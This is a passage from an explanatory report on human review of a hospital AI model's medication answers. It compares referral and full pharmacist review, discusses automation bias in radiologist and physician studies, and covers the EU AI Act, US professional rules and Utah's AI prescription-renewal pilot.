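The hospital should improve referral first, because each extra percentage point of errors referred removes 4 errors, while each extra point corrected by pharmacists removes 3. Even if pharmacists corrected every error referred to them, 200 errors would remain. If $r$ and $s$ are equally hard to raise by one percentage point, the hospital should raise whichever is lower. If reviewers rejected only 20% to 37% of wrong answers, as the radiologists who saw ranked lists did, the hospital should change the format first.

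A confidence figure that better separates wrong answers from right ones would be a better way to raise $r$ than referring more answers, because pharmacists would catch more errors for the same amount of work. The 9,000 answers that the assistant kept contain 200 errors, or about 1 in 45. If the current figure can't distinguish these errors from the right answers, another 1,000 referrals would include only about 22 errors. Pharmacists would correct 18 of them, compared with 240 in the first 1,000 referrals.

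Reviewing all 10,000 answers would leave 100 errors if the pharmacists still corrected 80% of the errors they reviewed. At five minutes per answer, the work would grow from 83 hours to 833, and the pharmacists might become less careful. They would also find errors less often, since 5% of all answers are wrong, compared with 30% of the referred answers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people monitor automated systems poorly when the systems rarely fail. If the pharmacists corrected fewer than 48% of the errors, full review would leave more errors than referral.

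A rate that low is possible. In the mammogram experiment from *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced radiologists did worse than that when the system's suggestion was wrong. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. A pharmacist checking a dose may do better than a radiologist interpreting a mammogram, because the pharmacist can look up the answer.

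Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose the pharmacists wrongly change 2% of the right answers they review. With referral, they see 700 right answers and wrongly change 14, for a total of 274 errors. With full review, they see 9,500 and wrongly change 190, for a total of 290. Full review would then be worse than referral even if the pharmacists never got tired. A rate of 2% isn't especially pessimistic, since the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning disagreed with 6% to 9% of GPT-4's right diagnoses. In that study, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, with or without its help.

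The calculation treats all errors alike. If the 200 unreviewed errors include most of the dangerous overdoses, the hospital could require review of every answer about a patient with kidney failure, whatever the assistant's confidence. This rule would supplement a confidence threshold based on the stakes, and would catch errors that the assistant makes with high confidence.

### What the law and professional rules require

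Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

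Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each answer, so Vinas and colleagues go too far in describing the Act as preventing AI systems from operating autonomously in high-risk fields. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. A hospital could meet the awareness requirement with a training course, but the physicians in the 2025 trial did worse with flawed advice even after a 20-hour course. The warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* at least appeared while physicians were working on a case.

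Professional rules usually hold the person who uses an answer responsible for it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises US lawyers that they could breach their duty of competence by relying on AI output without appropriate independent checking. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The US Federation of State Medical Boards similarly advised in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for their use of AI and accountable for harm that results.

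For its pilot, Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Patients who are harmed can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the system, along with a random sample of cases.

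The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, arguing that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state replied that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals. The Board's concern would apply even if the system followed every guideline, because a renewal can meet the guidelines when the patient would do better on another drug. Agreement rates between the system and physicians who read the same file might not reveal such cases.

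Making reviewers responsible doesn't give them the time or information to find errors. A hospital can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing answers with known errors into their queue, and removing those answers before they reach a doctor. If pharmacists caught 40 out of 50 planted errors, their true rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real mistakes, including missing warnings as well as wrong doses. The hospital should also count how many right answers the pharmacists change.
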